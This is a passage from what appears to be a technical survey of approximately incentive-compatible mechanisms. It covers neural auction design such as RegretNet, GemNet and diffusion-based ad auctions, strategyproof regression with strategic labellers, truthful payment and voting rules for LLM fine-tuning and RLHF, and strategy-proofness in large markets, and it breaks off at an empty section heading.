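She can't compute these averages exactly, so she draws $L$ valuation profiles from the known distribution and uses sample averages. Let $\hat r_i(w)$ be bidder $i$'s average regret in the sample. Training minimises

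$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_i p_i^w(v^{(\ell)}) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \hat r_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat r_i(w)\Big)^2,$$

which is known as an augmented Lagrangian. The first term is minus the revenue. The other two penalise regret, and the multipliers $\lambda_i$ rise for as long as regret remains. In Dütting and colleagues' experiments, the loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 profiles from a sample of 640,000.
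2. For each bidder in each profile, start from some false bid and improve it with 25 gradient steps. Each step moves the bid a little in the direction that raises her utility fastest.
3. Compute revenue from the honest bids and regret from the false ones, then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the penalised total.
4. After every 100 batches, raise each $\lambda_i$ by $\rho$ times bidder $i$'s remaining regret.

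The loop passes through the sample up to 80 times, and $\rho$ grows during training. Training mostly raises revenue at first and mostly reduces regret later.

An auction with low regret on the training sample could still have high regret on new profiles. Dütting and colleagues limit this risk with a generalisation bound. If no bundle is worth more than 1 to any of the $n$ bidders, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the sample, every auction the networks can represent satisfies

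$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i(w) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat r_i(w) + 2\Delta_L + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}},$$

where $r_i$ is the true expected regret and $C$ is a constant. The term $\Delta_L$ reflects how flexible the networks are. With $h$ hidden layers and $d$ weights, it is at most of order $\sqrt{hd/L}$, times a factor that grows only logarithmically. A similar inequality holds for revenue.

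The bound shows that a large enough sample is reliable, but it is too loose to certify the auctions in the experiments. For a small auction, two hidden layers of 100 nodes in each network give roughly 20,000 weights. With 640,000 profiles, $\Delta_L$ is around 1, ignoring constants, and regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The evidence for low regret therefore comes from tests on fresh profiles. The bound also assumes that $\hat r_i$ is based on the best possible lie, which a gradient search may not find.

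### Revenue when regret is positive

With one buyer and two items, RegretNet earned 0.554 on 10,000 fresh profiles, slightly more than any truthful mechanism can earn on average. Its regret was below 0.001. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to this remaining regret, although chance alone could produce a difference of this size in a sample this large. With two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, again with regret below 0.001, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from an earlier search among exactly truthful rules.

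Allowing some regret can raise revenue if buyers report honestly. Suppose a seller has a single item and one buyer, whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best truthful mechanism charges 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. Suppose the seller instead charges the buyer her reported value if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.6 if it is higher. The buyer can then gain at most 0.1 by lying, and average regret is 0.045. If she reports honestly, average revenue rises to 0.295. If she reports 0.5 whenever her value is above 0.5, it falls back to 0.25. The predicted increase therefore depends on the buyer passing up gains of up to 0.1.

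Subtracting average regret from revenue does not work in general, though it would give the right answer here. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) reports results for auctions in which each of two bidders values each of two items at either 3 or a higher number $b$. Andrew Yao had already worked out the optimum for this case. With $b = 7$, RegretNet earned 12.81, exceeding the optimum of 12.74 by about seven times its average regret of 0.0095. With $b = 3.5$, it had almost the same regret but earned 6.68, less than the optimum of 6.72.

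Methods that don't use neural networks can also produce inflated revenue. Dütting and colleagues tried an older method, which solves a linear program on a coarse grid of values and rounds each bid to the grid. With two bidders and three items, it took 69 hours and produced revenue of 1.53, compared with 9 hours and 1.29 for RegretNet. But the older method's regret was 0.019, and it charged some honest bidders more than their items were worth to them.

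### Lies that the search misses

Every regret figure above depends on how well the search finds profitable lies. A bidder's utility can have many local peaks as her false bid varies, and gradient steps may stop at a low one. The bidder could use any lie the search finds, so the search can understate regret but not overstate it. Checking every lie is impossible in larger auctions because 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items give $10^{30}$ combinations.

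*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of searching for profitable misreports differs greatly between papers. Dütting and colleagues tested their auctions with 1,000 random starting points and 2,000 steps from each. RegretFormer, a later network from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), used one starting point and 1,000 steps.

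You et al. search more efficiently by first finding the most profitable lie about each item separately, which takes only 1,000 trials per item. They then start gradient searches from each of these lies and from all of them combined, adding random starting points for RegretFormer. In an auction with five bidders and ten items, this method took 1.2 hours and found as much regret as a conventional search that took 217 hours.

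| Setting | Network | Revenue | Regret with original search | Regret with new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | RegretNet | 0.878 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | RegretFormer | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.022 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.366 |

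RegretNet's original regret figures held up well under the new search. ALGnet, which treats training as a game between the auctioneer and a player who learns to misreport, had about three times the regret originally measured. The best lies about a single item alone gained 0.0022 on average, so the original search had missed even some of these. RegretFormer's regret in the larger auction was about 70 times the original figure, so its revenue lead over RegretNet probably comes from incentives to lie that its own search missed. Training RegretFormer to a stricter regret target did not solve the problem. With two bidders and two items, its regret was then 0.00004 under the original search but 0.018 under the new one.

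Training may even make profitable lies harder to find. The penalty covers only the lies that the search finds, so an auction whose profitable lies are all missed is penalized no more than an auction that has none. A designer who trains with a weak search should therefore test with a much stronger one.

### Networks that are always truthful

Other designs restrict the networks so that the auction is exactly truthful whatever the weights are. Training can then optimize for revenue alone, and if it goes badly, the seller earns less but bidders still have no reason to lie.

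With a single buyer, learning a menu is enough, like the two prices at the start of this section. RochetNet, also by Dütting and colleagues, learns up to 1,000 options. Option $j$ gives the buyer each item with certain probabilities $q_j$ for a price $t_j$. The mechanism uses her reported values $v$ to pick the option with the highest $q_j \cdot v - t_j$, or nothing if every option would leave her worse off. Her report doesn't affect the menu, so she does best by reporting her true values. After less than ten minutes of training, RochetNet earned 0.550 in the example with two items, which matches the optimum.

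With a single item and several bidders, Myerson's lemma lets the designer learn only a monotone allocation rule. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trains RegretNet for bidders whose values are correlated, then discards the payment network. Every resulting auction was exactly strategyproof, according to an exhaustive check by mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both whole numbers and fractions. The check took between 21 and 100 minutes for ten of the auctions.

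For several bidders and several items, one option is an affine maximiser, which is VCG with adjustable weights. It chooses the allocation $x^*$ that maximises

$$\sum_i a_i \hat v_i(x) + c(x),$$

where $a_i$ is bidder $i$'s weight and $c(x)$ is a bonus for allocation $x$. Bidder $i$ pays

$$p_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\Big[\max_x \Big(\sum_{j \ne i} a_j \hat v_j(x) + c(x)\Big) - \sum_{j \ne i} a_j \hat v_j(x^*) - c(x^*)\Big].$$

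A bidder's utility multiplied by her weight $a_i$ is then the weighted total computed with her true value, minus a term she can't influence, so honesty is optimal for the same reason as under VCG. The bonuses can raise revenue. With one bidder and one item, a bonus of 0.5 for leaving the item unsold acts as a minimum price of 0.5. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) trains the weights, the bonuses and the list of possible allocations, which can include lotteries.

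Roberts's theorem leaves essentially no truthful rules other than affine maximizers when valuations are unrestricted. But here each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items, and some other truthful auctions earn more under this restriction. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) finds such auctions by extending menus to several bidders. A network generates each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids, and each bidder gets the option that is best for her according to her own bid. However, the options chosen for two bidders may include the same item.

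Suppose bidder 1 chooses item A. Bidder 2 values A at 0.6 and B at 0.7, and her menu offers both for 0.9 or B alone for 0.5. She would gain 0.4 from the pair and 0.2 from B, so she too would take A. The auctioneer can't cut back her allocation after seeing the conflict, because the cut would depend on bidder 1's choice, which depends on her own bid. But if the price of the pair is above 1.1, she will choose B alone. That price may depend on bidder 1's bid, but it must be the same whatever bidder 2 bids.

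Wang and colleagues penalise such conflicts during training and remove the remaining ones afterwards by changing prices. They solve a mixed-integer program for each point on a grid of bids where a conflict may occur. Because menus change slowly between grid points, a small safety margin at each point prevents conflicts in between. For two bidders and two items, they solved 3,527 programs. Several shortcuts reduced the average time per program from nearly three hours to about one second.

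The table compares revenue in four of their settings with uniform values. In the last setting, each bidder wants only one item. The regret-based column gives the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results.

| Setting | Affine maximiser | GemNet | Regret-based | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.28 | 2.31 | 2.44 | 0.0015 |
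| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 2 bidders, 10 items, one each | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 | 0.0049 |

GemNet earned up to 11% more than the affine maximiser and 0.2% to 5% less than the regret-based auctions. In a fifth setting, with three bidders and five items, GemNet earned 3.12, while the regret-based auction earned 2.65, slightly less than running Myerson's auction separately for each item.

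Jiang and colleagues have since shown that some of the regret-based revenue is unattainable for any truthful auction. They replace the truthfulness constraints with penalties for violating them. For any suitable penalties, the maximum of the new problem is at least the best truthful revenue. A neural network searches for the penalties that make this maximum as low as possible. For two bidders and two items, this gives an upper bound of 0.892. GemNet earned 0.876 in their comparison, so no truthful auction can beat it by more than 1.8%. The regret-based figure of 0.908 is above the bound.

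Jiang and colleagues attribute the 0.908 to RegretNet, but it probably belongs to RegretFormer, since it matches the figure in Wang and colleagues' comparison. RegretNet's original 0.878 is below the limit and almost equal to GemNet's revenue. This supports Dütting and colleagues' early argument that RegretNet's tiny regret was unlikely to explain its lead over older truthful auctions. The evidence is less clear for three bidders and two items, because the regret-based auction earned 1.111, between GemNet's 1.079 and the limit of 1.120.

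In these small auctions, a designer therefore gains little revenue by tolerating regret. Regret-based training is still easier to adapt to new settings because it needs neither compatible menus nor a program for each grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. GemNet also covers only bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values or want a single item. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) cites later work that extends menus to auctions with very many possible bundles. To audit auctions that lack a guarantee, the paper proposes altering a trained network's internal features and observing how allocations, payments and incentives change.

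### An auction for a shared advertisement

A designer can't always list the possible outcomes. If several companies share a banner advertisement, for example, the outcome could be any image. *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing image generator as the allocation rule and adds payments to it. Each advertiser has a public caption, such as "Gatorade bottle", and a private value per unit of alignment, a score for how well the image matches the caption. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Higher bids give a caption more influence over these steps. The auctioneer generates several images and shows the one with the highest total reported value.

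Each advertiser's type is a single number, so Myerson's formula gives the payments, with her expected alignment in place of the quantity she is allocated. The formula works only if a higher bid never lowers her expected alignment. Her payment depends on what that alignment would have been at every lower bid.

Sun and colleagues tested this with two advertisers and two sets of captions. They held one bid at 0.3 and estimated the other advertiser's alignment at 21 different bids, which required 525 images per curve. The curves rose approximately with the bid. At every tested value from 0.1 to 0.9, lying could increase the advertiser's expected utility by less than 4%.

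The 4% figure covers only part of the possible error. Sun and colleagues computed payments and utilities from the same estimated curve, so regret would have been zero if that curve had never dipped. In a live auction, random variation between images would add further error to the payments. The percentage may also make the incentive to misreport look small, because the advertiser's honest utility includes any alignment she would get for free by bidding zero.

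Generating hundreds of images to set one payment is slow, so Sun and colleagues also tried VCG-style payments, which require only rerunning the generator without the advertiser being charged. Relative regret was about ten times higher with these payments, though mostly below 10%. When a single run determined both the image and the payments, average relative regret stayed below 15% with 50 candidate images. As in Kothari and colleagues' auction, a bidder can gain by steering an imperfect search towards a better outcome, and generating more candidates reduces this gain. VCG-style payments might also discourage false captions, whereas using the Myerson payments requires assuming that captions are truthful, but Sun and colleagues did not test this possible benefit.

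The auction has this regret, but it can create more value than one with a single winner. Total value was up to 15% higher with two advertisers and up to 23% higher with five. For direct competitors, such as two coffee chains, the gain was at most 3%. These gains are measured by the alignment score, but an advertiser may well value a banner less if it also shows a rival's product.

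## Learning from data that interested parties report

The neural auctions in the previous section learn from valuations that the designer draws from a known distribution, so nobody can gain by tampering with the training data. But if the people who supply the data care about what a program learns from it, the training procedure is a mechanism in which the data are the reports and the trained function is the outcome.

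Dekel and colleagues, who first published on this problem in 2008, give the example of a search company that hires people to score how well web pages answer queries, then trains its ranking function on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines rank the car manufacturer's page first. An expert who loves animals may give that page an unfairly low score to move up pages about the big cat, and a car enthusiast may respond by scoring it too high. The fashion chain Zara had a similar problem with store managers, whose requests fed into its demand forecasts. Managers often asked for more than they needed when they suspected the warehouse was short of a popular item.

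Participant $i$ thinks that the right output for input $x$ is $o_i(x)$, and a probability distribution $\rho_i$ describes how much she cares about each input. In the example, an input is a query paired with a page, and the animal lover's distribution puts more weight on queries about animals. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the right output, usually by the absolute difference or its square. Her individual risk under a function $f$ is her average loss,

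$$R_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_i}\big[\ell(f(x), o_i(x))\big].$$

The global risk is the average of these individual risks over the $n$ participants, and the designer wants to make it small. She can't compute it, so she draws $m$ inputs from each $\rho_i$ and asks participant $i$ to label them. The average loss on these labels is the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation, or plain fitting, means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from some allowed class, such as all straight lines. Participants can lie about the labels but not about the inputs, so the designer must know which inputs each of them cares about.

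### One label each

Suppose three participants each hold one number, 2, 4 and 9, and the designer fits a single constant to them. Squared loss produces the mean, 5, and absolute loss produces the median, 4. Under the mean, the third participant can report 21 instead of 9, which moves the outcome to (2 + 4 + 21)/3 = 9, the value she wants. Under the median, any report above 4 leaves the outcome at 4, and any report below 4 moves it further from her 9. Similarly, the participant with 2 can't bring the median closer to 2, and the one with 4 is already satisfied. The first and third can't both gain by misreporting together, because they are on opposite sides of 4 and any change in the median hurts one of them.

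Dekel and colleagues proved that this resistance to lying extends beyond constant functions. If each participant cares about a single input, the allowed functions form a convex set, and a fixed rule breaks ties, then minimizing total absolute loss is group strategyproof. Whenever a coalition's lies change the fitted function, at least one of the liars ends up with a larger error. Absolute loss pulls the fit towards every label equally, regardless of distance, so exaggerating doesn't increase a participant's pull. With squared loss, the pull grows with distance. For any loss that grows faster than linearly in this way, a participant can gain by lying unless the function already fits her label exactly or can't reach it.

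A loss that grows more slowly than distance doesn't prevent misreporting either. Suppose the loss is the square root of the distance and the participants' true values are 1, 2, 4 and 6. The constant with the lowest total loss is then 2. If the participant whose value is 6 reports 4 instead, that constant becomes 4, which is closer to her true value.

Requiring exact truthfulness can increase the squared error, which statisticians usually want to keep small. If 51 people hold the value 0 and 49 hold the value 1, the median is 0 and the total squared error is 49, while the mean would reduce it to about 25. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares. They also showed that absolute-loss fitting remains group strategyproof if the designer gives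 the points different weights, fixed in advance, or adds a convex penalty for complicated functions.

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, used such weights to settle how high the price is. Their rule gives more weight to points where the public inputs let the model change its prediction easily. For a model with $d$ free coefficients, its squared error is at most $d + 1$ times the minimum, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. A lottery can do better if honesty only has to be optimal on average over the draw, but this depends on how participants judge their own errors:

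| Free coefficients | No lottery | Lottery, participants minimise absolute error | Lottery, participants minimise squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 (a line) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 | 11 |

To fit a constant, the best lottery returns the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise one of the three reports at random. Suppose a participant whose true value is 9 adds 3 to her report. She then has a 1/2 chance of getting the mean, which is now 1 closer to 9, and a 1/6 chance of getting her own report, which is 3 too high. If she minimises absolute error, these effects cancel and she gains nothing. If she minimises squared error, the same lie lowers her expected loss from 20.3 to 18.3.

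The lottery's guarantee is better in the worst case, but on some data the lottery does worse than the median. With the numbers 2, 4 and 9, its expected total squared error is 39, compared with 29 for the median and 26 for the mean. Some evidence suggests that truthful rules change how people report. In a laboratory experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method of fitting a line.

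### From the sample to everything a participant cares about

Plain fitting stops being truthful when participants each supply several labels, even with absolute loss. Suppose one participant's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, another's are 0, 0 and 1, and the designer fits a constant. The constants 0 and 1 fit equally well, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, so the first participant's average error is 2/3. If she reports 1, 1 and 1, the best fit becomes 1 and her average error falls to 1/3.

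Dekel and colleagues first consider VCG payments, which charge each participant for the error that her labels cause the others. If participants care only about the sampled inputs, honesty is exactly optimal for any loss function. But an expert cares about all the queries in her field, and the sample may misrepresent them. If the sample contains too few animal queries, she may exaggerate her labels on those few to compensate.

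The possible gain from such a lie is small if the sample is representative. Let $\hat R_i(f)$ be participant $i$'s average loss on her sampled inputs, judged by her true labels, and suppose it is within γ/2 of her true risk $R_i(f)$ for every function in the class. If she is honest, the mechanism chooses $f$ and charges her $p$. If she lies, it chooses $f'$ and charges her $p'$. Because the mechanism is truthful on the sample, $\hat R_i(f) + p \le \hat R_i(f') + p'$. Therefore

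$$R_i(f) + p \;\le\; \hat R_i(f) + p + \frac{\gamma}{2} \;\le\; \hat R_i(f') + p' + \frac{\gamma}{2} \;\le\; R_i(f') + p' + \gamma.$$

An agent who lies lowers her total cost by at most γ. The sample has to be accurate for every function at once because her lie could make the mechanism choose any of them. The argument doesn't depend on VCG, so any mechanism that is truthful on the sample becomes γ-incentive compatible, with or without payments.

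For a class of functions with bounded complexity, a sample of order $\log(1/\delta)/\gamma^2$ inputs makes this condition hold for one participant with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Covering all $n$ participants at once adds a term of order $\log(n)/\gamma^2$. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constants, a γ of 0.1 and a δ of 0.01 require about 460 labels from each participant, and covering a thousand participants at once requires about 690 more from each. For a γ of 0.01, both numbers are a hundred times larger.

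The designer would need most of these labels even to learn an accurate function from honest people, and only the term with $\log n$ is new. With honest labels, the global risk is within γ of the lowest possible. However, charging internet users may be impractical, and members of a coalition can lie in ways that lower one another's payments. The designer must also find the best-fitting function exactly, which is infeasible for some classes of functions.

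### Fitting without payments

For settings without money, Dekel and colleagues propose a mechanism called project-and-fit, which uses absolute loss. For each participant, the designer finds the function that best fits that participant's labels and replaces the labels with the function's values. The designer then fits one function to all the replaced labels. In the example above, the first participant's labels 1, 1 and 0 become 1, 1 and 1, which is the change that participant would otherwise have made by lying.

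Project-and-fit is group strategyproof on the sample when the functions being fitted are constants or lines through the origin in one variable. By the sample-to-population argument, any coalition then contains someone who gains no more than γ by misreporting. The fit can be much worse than with payments, since the global risk can be up to three times the minimum, plus γ.

The factor of three arises because the mechanism counts participants by their majority opinion. Suppose 101 raters give 101 labels each. Fifty-one raters each give 51 ones and 50 zeros, and the other 50 give only zeros. Project-and-fit turns all the first group's labels into ones, so the median is 1, although about three quarters of the original labels are zeros. The total error is 7,600, compared with 2,601 if the mechanism had returned 0.

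No truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee an error less than three times the minimum, even with two participants. Suppose one participant labels everything $y$ and the other labels everything $y'$. Dekel and colleagues show that for some widely separated pairs of values, a truthful mechanism must return almost exactly one of the two, say $y$. Now suppose that just over half of the first participant's labels are $y$ and the rest are $y'$. Her favourite constant is still $y$, and she could get almost exactly that by labelling everything $y$, so a truthful mechanism must still return almost $y$. But nearly three quarters of all labels are now $y'$, so the error is about three times the minimum.

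Good truthful mechanisms seem unlikely for richer classes of functions. Participants can manipulate project-and-fit even when the class is straight lines that needn't pass through the origin. For linear functions of two or more variables, Dekel and colleagues conjecture, based on related theorems about voting, that if everyone labels at least three points, any truthful mechanism that can return every function in the class must let one participant dictate the result. A dictator's choice can be arbitrarily worse than the best fit. A larger sample wouldn't help, because γ covers only sampling error and the mechanism must first be truthful on the sample.

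### Paying for influence over a language model

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators can have reason to misreport once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Pooling everyone's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, which scores each response by how often it beats the others. An annotator can then help her favourite response by voting against its closest rival, even when she likes the rival.

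Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a platform that trains one model for several groups, such as departments of a company. Group $i$ reports its size $w_i$ and a reward model that gives each response a score. The platform chooses the model $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta),$$

where $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score that the group's reward model gives to the responses of $\theta$, and $D(\theta)$ is a penalty for moving far from the initial model. Without payments, lying is nearly always profitable. A group that values every response at least a little, but some more than others, can gain by giving its least favourite response an even lower score, whatever the other groups report.

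The penalty $D$ adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each outcome, so the affine maximiser payments from the previous section apply. Under these payments, reporting both size and preferences honestly is exactly optimal for a group, and honest groups never lose by taking part. For common penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect.

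The guarantee becomes approximate if the platform uses a noisy version of each reward model. If every noisy score is within ε of the reported one, a group can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. The argument is the same as for samples, with $w_i\varepsilon$ in place of γ/2, because the noise changes the group's value for any model by at most $w_i\varepsilon$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 2% of the most the group could get from any model.

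These payments don't worsen the fit, because the platform still trains the model with the highest total. But they require more computation, since calculating each group's payment takes another training run without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs. But those versions depend on the group's report, so the mechanism is no longer exactly truthful. Alternatively, the platform can stop the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may require it to pay some groups.

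In some experiments with Llama-2 7B, one group wanted harmless responses and the other humorous ones. In others, one group wanted good summaries and the other faithful ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group, but the payments cancelled the gain. The theory already guaranteed that they would, because the platform found the exact optimum among a limited set of merged models. The experiments mainly show that a group can gain from simple lies when there are no payments.

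People may find it easier to compare two options than to supply a full reward model. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, the planner of an electricity market estimates each participant's costs from $K$ such comparisons, assuming that costs are linear in $d$ known features. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no one can gain more than order $d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/K}$ by lying, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons. An honest participant may also lose up to the bound by taking part, and with $n$ participants the total cost may exceed the minimum by roughly $n$ times the bound.

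### Preference training without payments

Annotators don't usually pay for their influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines what is possible without payments when each of $k$ labellers compares $n$ pairs of responses. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features.

Labellers can manipulate existing methods that estimate their feature weights and maximise the total reward. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeller 2 only about the second. Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first. If both labellers are honest, the method picks A, for a total reward of 1, of which labeller 1 gets 1/2. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's reported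 total falls to 1/2 and the method picks B. She then gets 3/4, and labeller 2 gets nothing. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all of the achievable reward.

Exact strategyproofness also severely limits the reward a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with $k$ labellers, an exactly strategyproof method can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average reward (1% for a hundred labellers), however many comparisons it has.

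Their own method takes the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature, then trains the model to do well under the least favourable medians that are consistent with the data. They assume that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. If the weights were known exactly, the method would then amount to a majority vote on each feature, and exaggeration would be useless. So the assumption about features, more than the tolerance, is what lets the method escape the $1/k$ limit. The tolerance is needed because the weights are only estimates. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, labeller $i$ can gain at most an amount of order

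$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could behave.

The average reward falls short of the optimum by two terms. The first is an estimation error, which shrinks as labellers make more comparisons but carries an extra factor of $k$, the number of labellers. The second comes from using the median instead of the mean. It is of order $\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k}$ and shrinks only as $k$ grows. It can vanish only if the median and mean agree in a large population. If two thirds of labellers have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and the rest have a weight of 1, the mean is about 0.27 but the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are.

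Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for exactly strategyproof rules when the designer receives the linear preferences directly instead of estimating them. One family of rules holds a separate vote on each question the model will face, and extra support for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A special case is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. The designer can train a single model whose random answers give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, or arbitrarily close to it.

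Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches such a vote as labellers become perfectly consistent, provided the training questions resemble those the model will face. The methods above can be manipulated because labellers can exaggerate their weights, whereas a perfectly consistent labeller has only one vote per question. A less consistent labeller, who honestly prefers A only 60% of the time, could gain by always choosing it. The result also applies to a model that answers at random in proportion to its learned preferences. Training the model to give only the highest-scoring answer would probably bring back the incentive to vote against close rivals.

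Random dictatorship has no useful worst-case guarantee. If most participants slightly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer the other, the majority usually prevails, and welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. On data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. The researchers treated the recorded choices as honest, so their results measure the welfare lost under the rule but not how much misreporting it would prevent.

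## Mechanisms in which each participant has little influence

A participant can gain from lying only if the lie changes the outcome or their payment, so a designer can keep γ small by limiting how much any single report can change either. In some large markets, each report already has little effect. In others, the designer can add randomness to the outcome.

### Prices in large economies

Textbook models of competition assume that people treat prices as given. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, examined how much a consumer could gain by manipulating prices. She can generally gain something by misreporting her demand, but the most she can gain goes to zero as the economy grows by replication, that is, by adding copies of the original consumers.

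The gain from lying can shrink quickly as a market grows. Suppose $n$ buyers each want $2 - p$ units of grain at price $p$, and $n$ sellers can each produce $q$ units at a cost of $q^2/2$. If everyone is honest, the price is 1 and each seller makes a profit of 1/2. A seller who knows all the other reports can raise the price by pretending she is willing to supply a little less. The most she can gain is $1/(8n^2 - 2)$, which is 1/6 with one buyer and one seller, about 0.00125 with ten of each, and about 0.0000125 with a hundred of each.

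For economies that grow in other ways, Postlewaite and Roberts require the equilibrium prices of the limiting economy to vary continuously. Without this condition, a tiny change in demand can make the price jump. Suppose a seller auctions $k$ identical units at a uniform price equal to the highest losing bid. One bidder wants two units and values each at 10. Another $k - 1$ bidders each bid 9 for one unit, and everyone else bids 1. If she bids honestly, the price is 9 and she gains 2. If she asks for only one unit, the price drops to 1 and she gains 9. Lying therefore increases her gain by 7, however large $k$ is.

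### Strategy-proofness in the large

Such a precise arrangement of bids is unlikely to come about by chance. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, therefore propose a test that averages over the other reports. A mechanism passes if, for every tolerance γ > 0 and every distribution $m$ that gives each possible report a positive probability, there is a market size $n_0$ beyond which

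$$\mathbb{E}_{r_{-i} \sim m}\big[\, u_i(t_i', r_{-i}) - u_i(t_i, r_{-i}) \,\big] \;\le\; \gamma$$

for every true type $t_i$ and every misreport $t_i'$. The others' reports $r_{-i}$ are independent draws from $m$. This is an interim gain, but the designer doesn't need to know $m$ or assume that the others are honest, because the condition covers every such distribution. Its weakness is that $n_0$ can depend on $m$, so passing the test says nothing about whether a particular market is large enough.

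Azevedo and Budish also describe the test in terms of prices, saying that a participant who believes her report can't affect them should have no reason to lie. The uniform-price auction passes because, with many independent bids, one bidder hardly ever moves the price, and at a fixed price she does best by asking for exactly the units that are worth more to her than they cost. The pay-your-bid auction fails. If the lowest winning bid settles at about 6, a bidder who values a unit at 10 saves almost 4 by bidding just over 6 instead of 10, however many rivals she has.

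In mechanisms without money, something else can act like a price, such as the chance of getting into a popular school. Under the "Boston" rule, each school first admits students who ranked it first. Suppose a student values school A at 1, school B at 0.8 and school C at 0. Both A and B fill up in the first round. A student who ranks A first gets into A with probability 1/3, and a student who ranks B first gets into B with probability 9/10. If she honestly ranks A first, her expected utility is 0.33, because B is already full if A rejects her. If she ranks B first, it is 0.72. Under deferred acceptance, all admissions are provisional until the end, so a student whom A rejects has the same chance at B as if she had ranked B first.

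Universities can allocate courses by a points auction, in which students divide a budget of 1,000 points among courses and the highest bids win. Suppose a student's true values for two courses are 600 and 400, and the lowest winning bids are 100 and 500. If she bids her true values, she loses the second course, but if she bids 200 and 800, she gets both. A draft in which students take turns also rewards misreporting, because a student can gain by picking popular courses before they fill up, even ahead of courses she prefers. A third mechanism gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money, finds prices at which demand approximately matches the number of seats, and buys each student the best schedule she can afford according to her report. This mechanism is approximately incentive compatible when there are many students.

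| What the mechanism allocates | Lying can pay even in a large market | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units, for money | Pay-your-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| School places | Boston rule | Deferred acceptance |
| Courses | Points auction, draft | Artificial market with nearly equal budgets |

Deferred acceptance is exactly strategyproof for students, but when students tend to want the same schools, it can leave them with places they would happily swap with each other. *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* proposes a variant that is efficient, stable and incentive compatible in the limit as the market grows, and reports that the variant performed well in a calibration on New York City school data.

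### Fairness as a source of incentives

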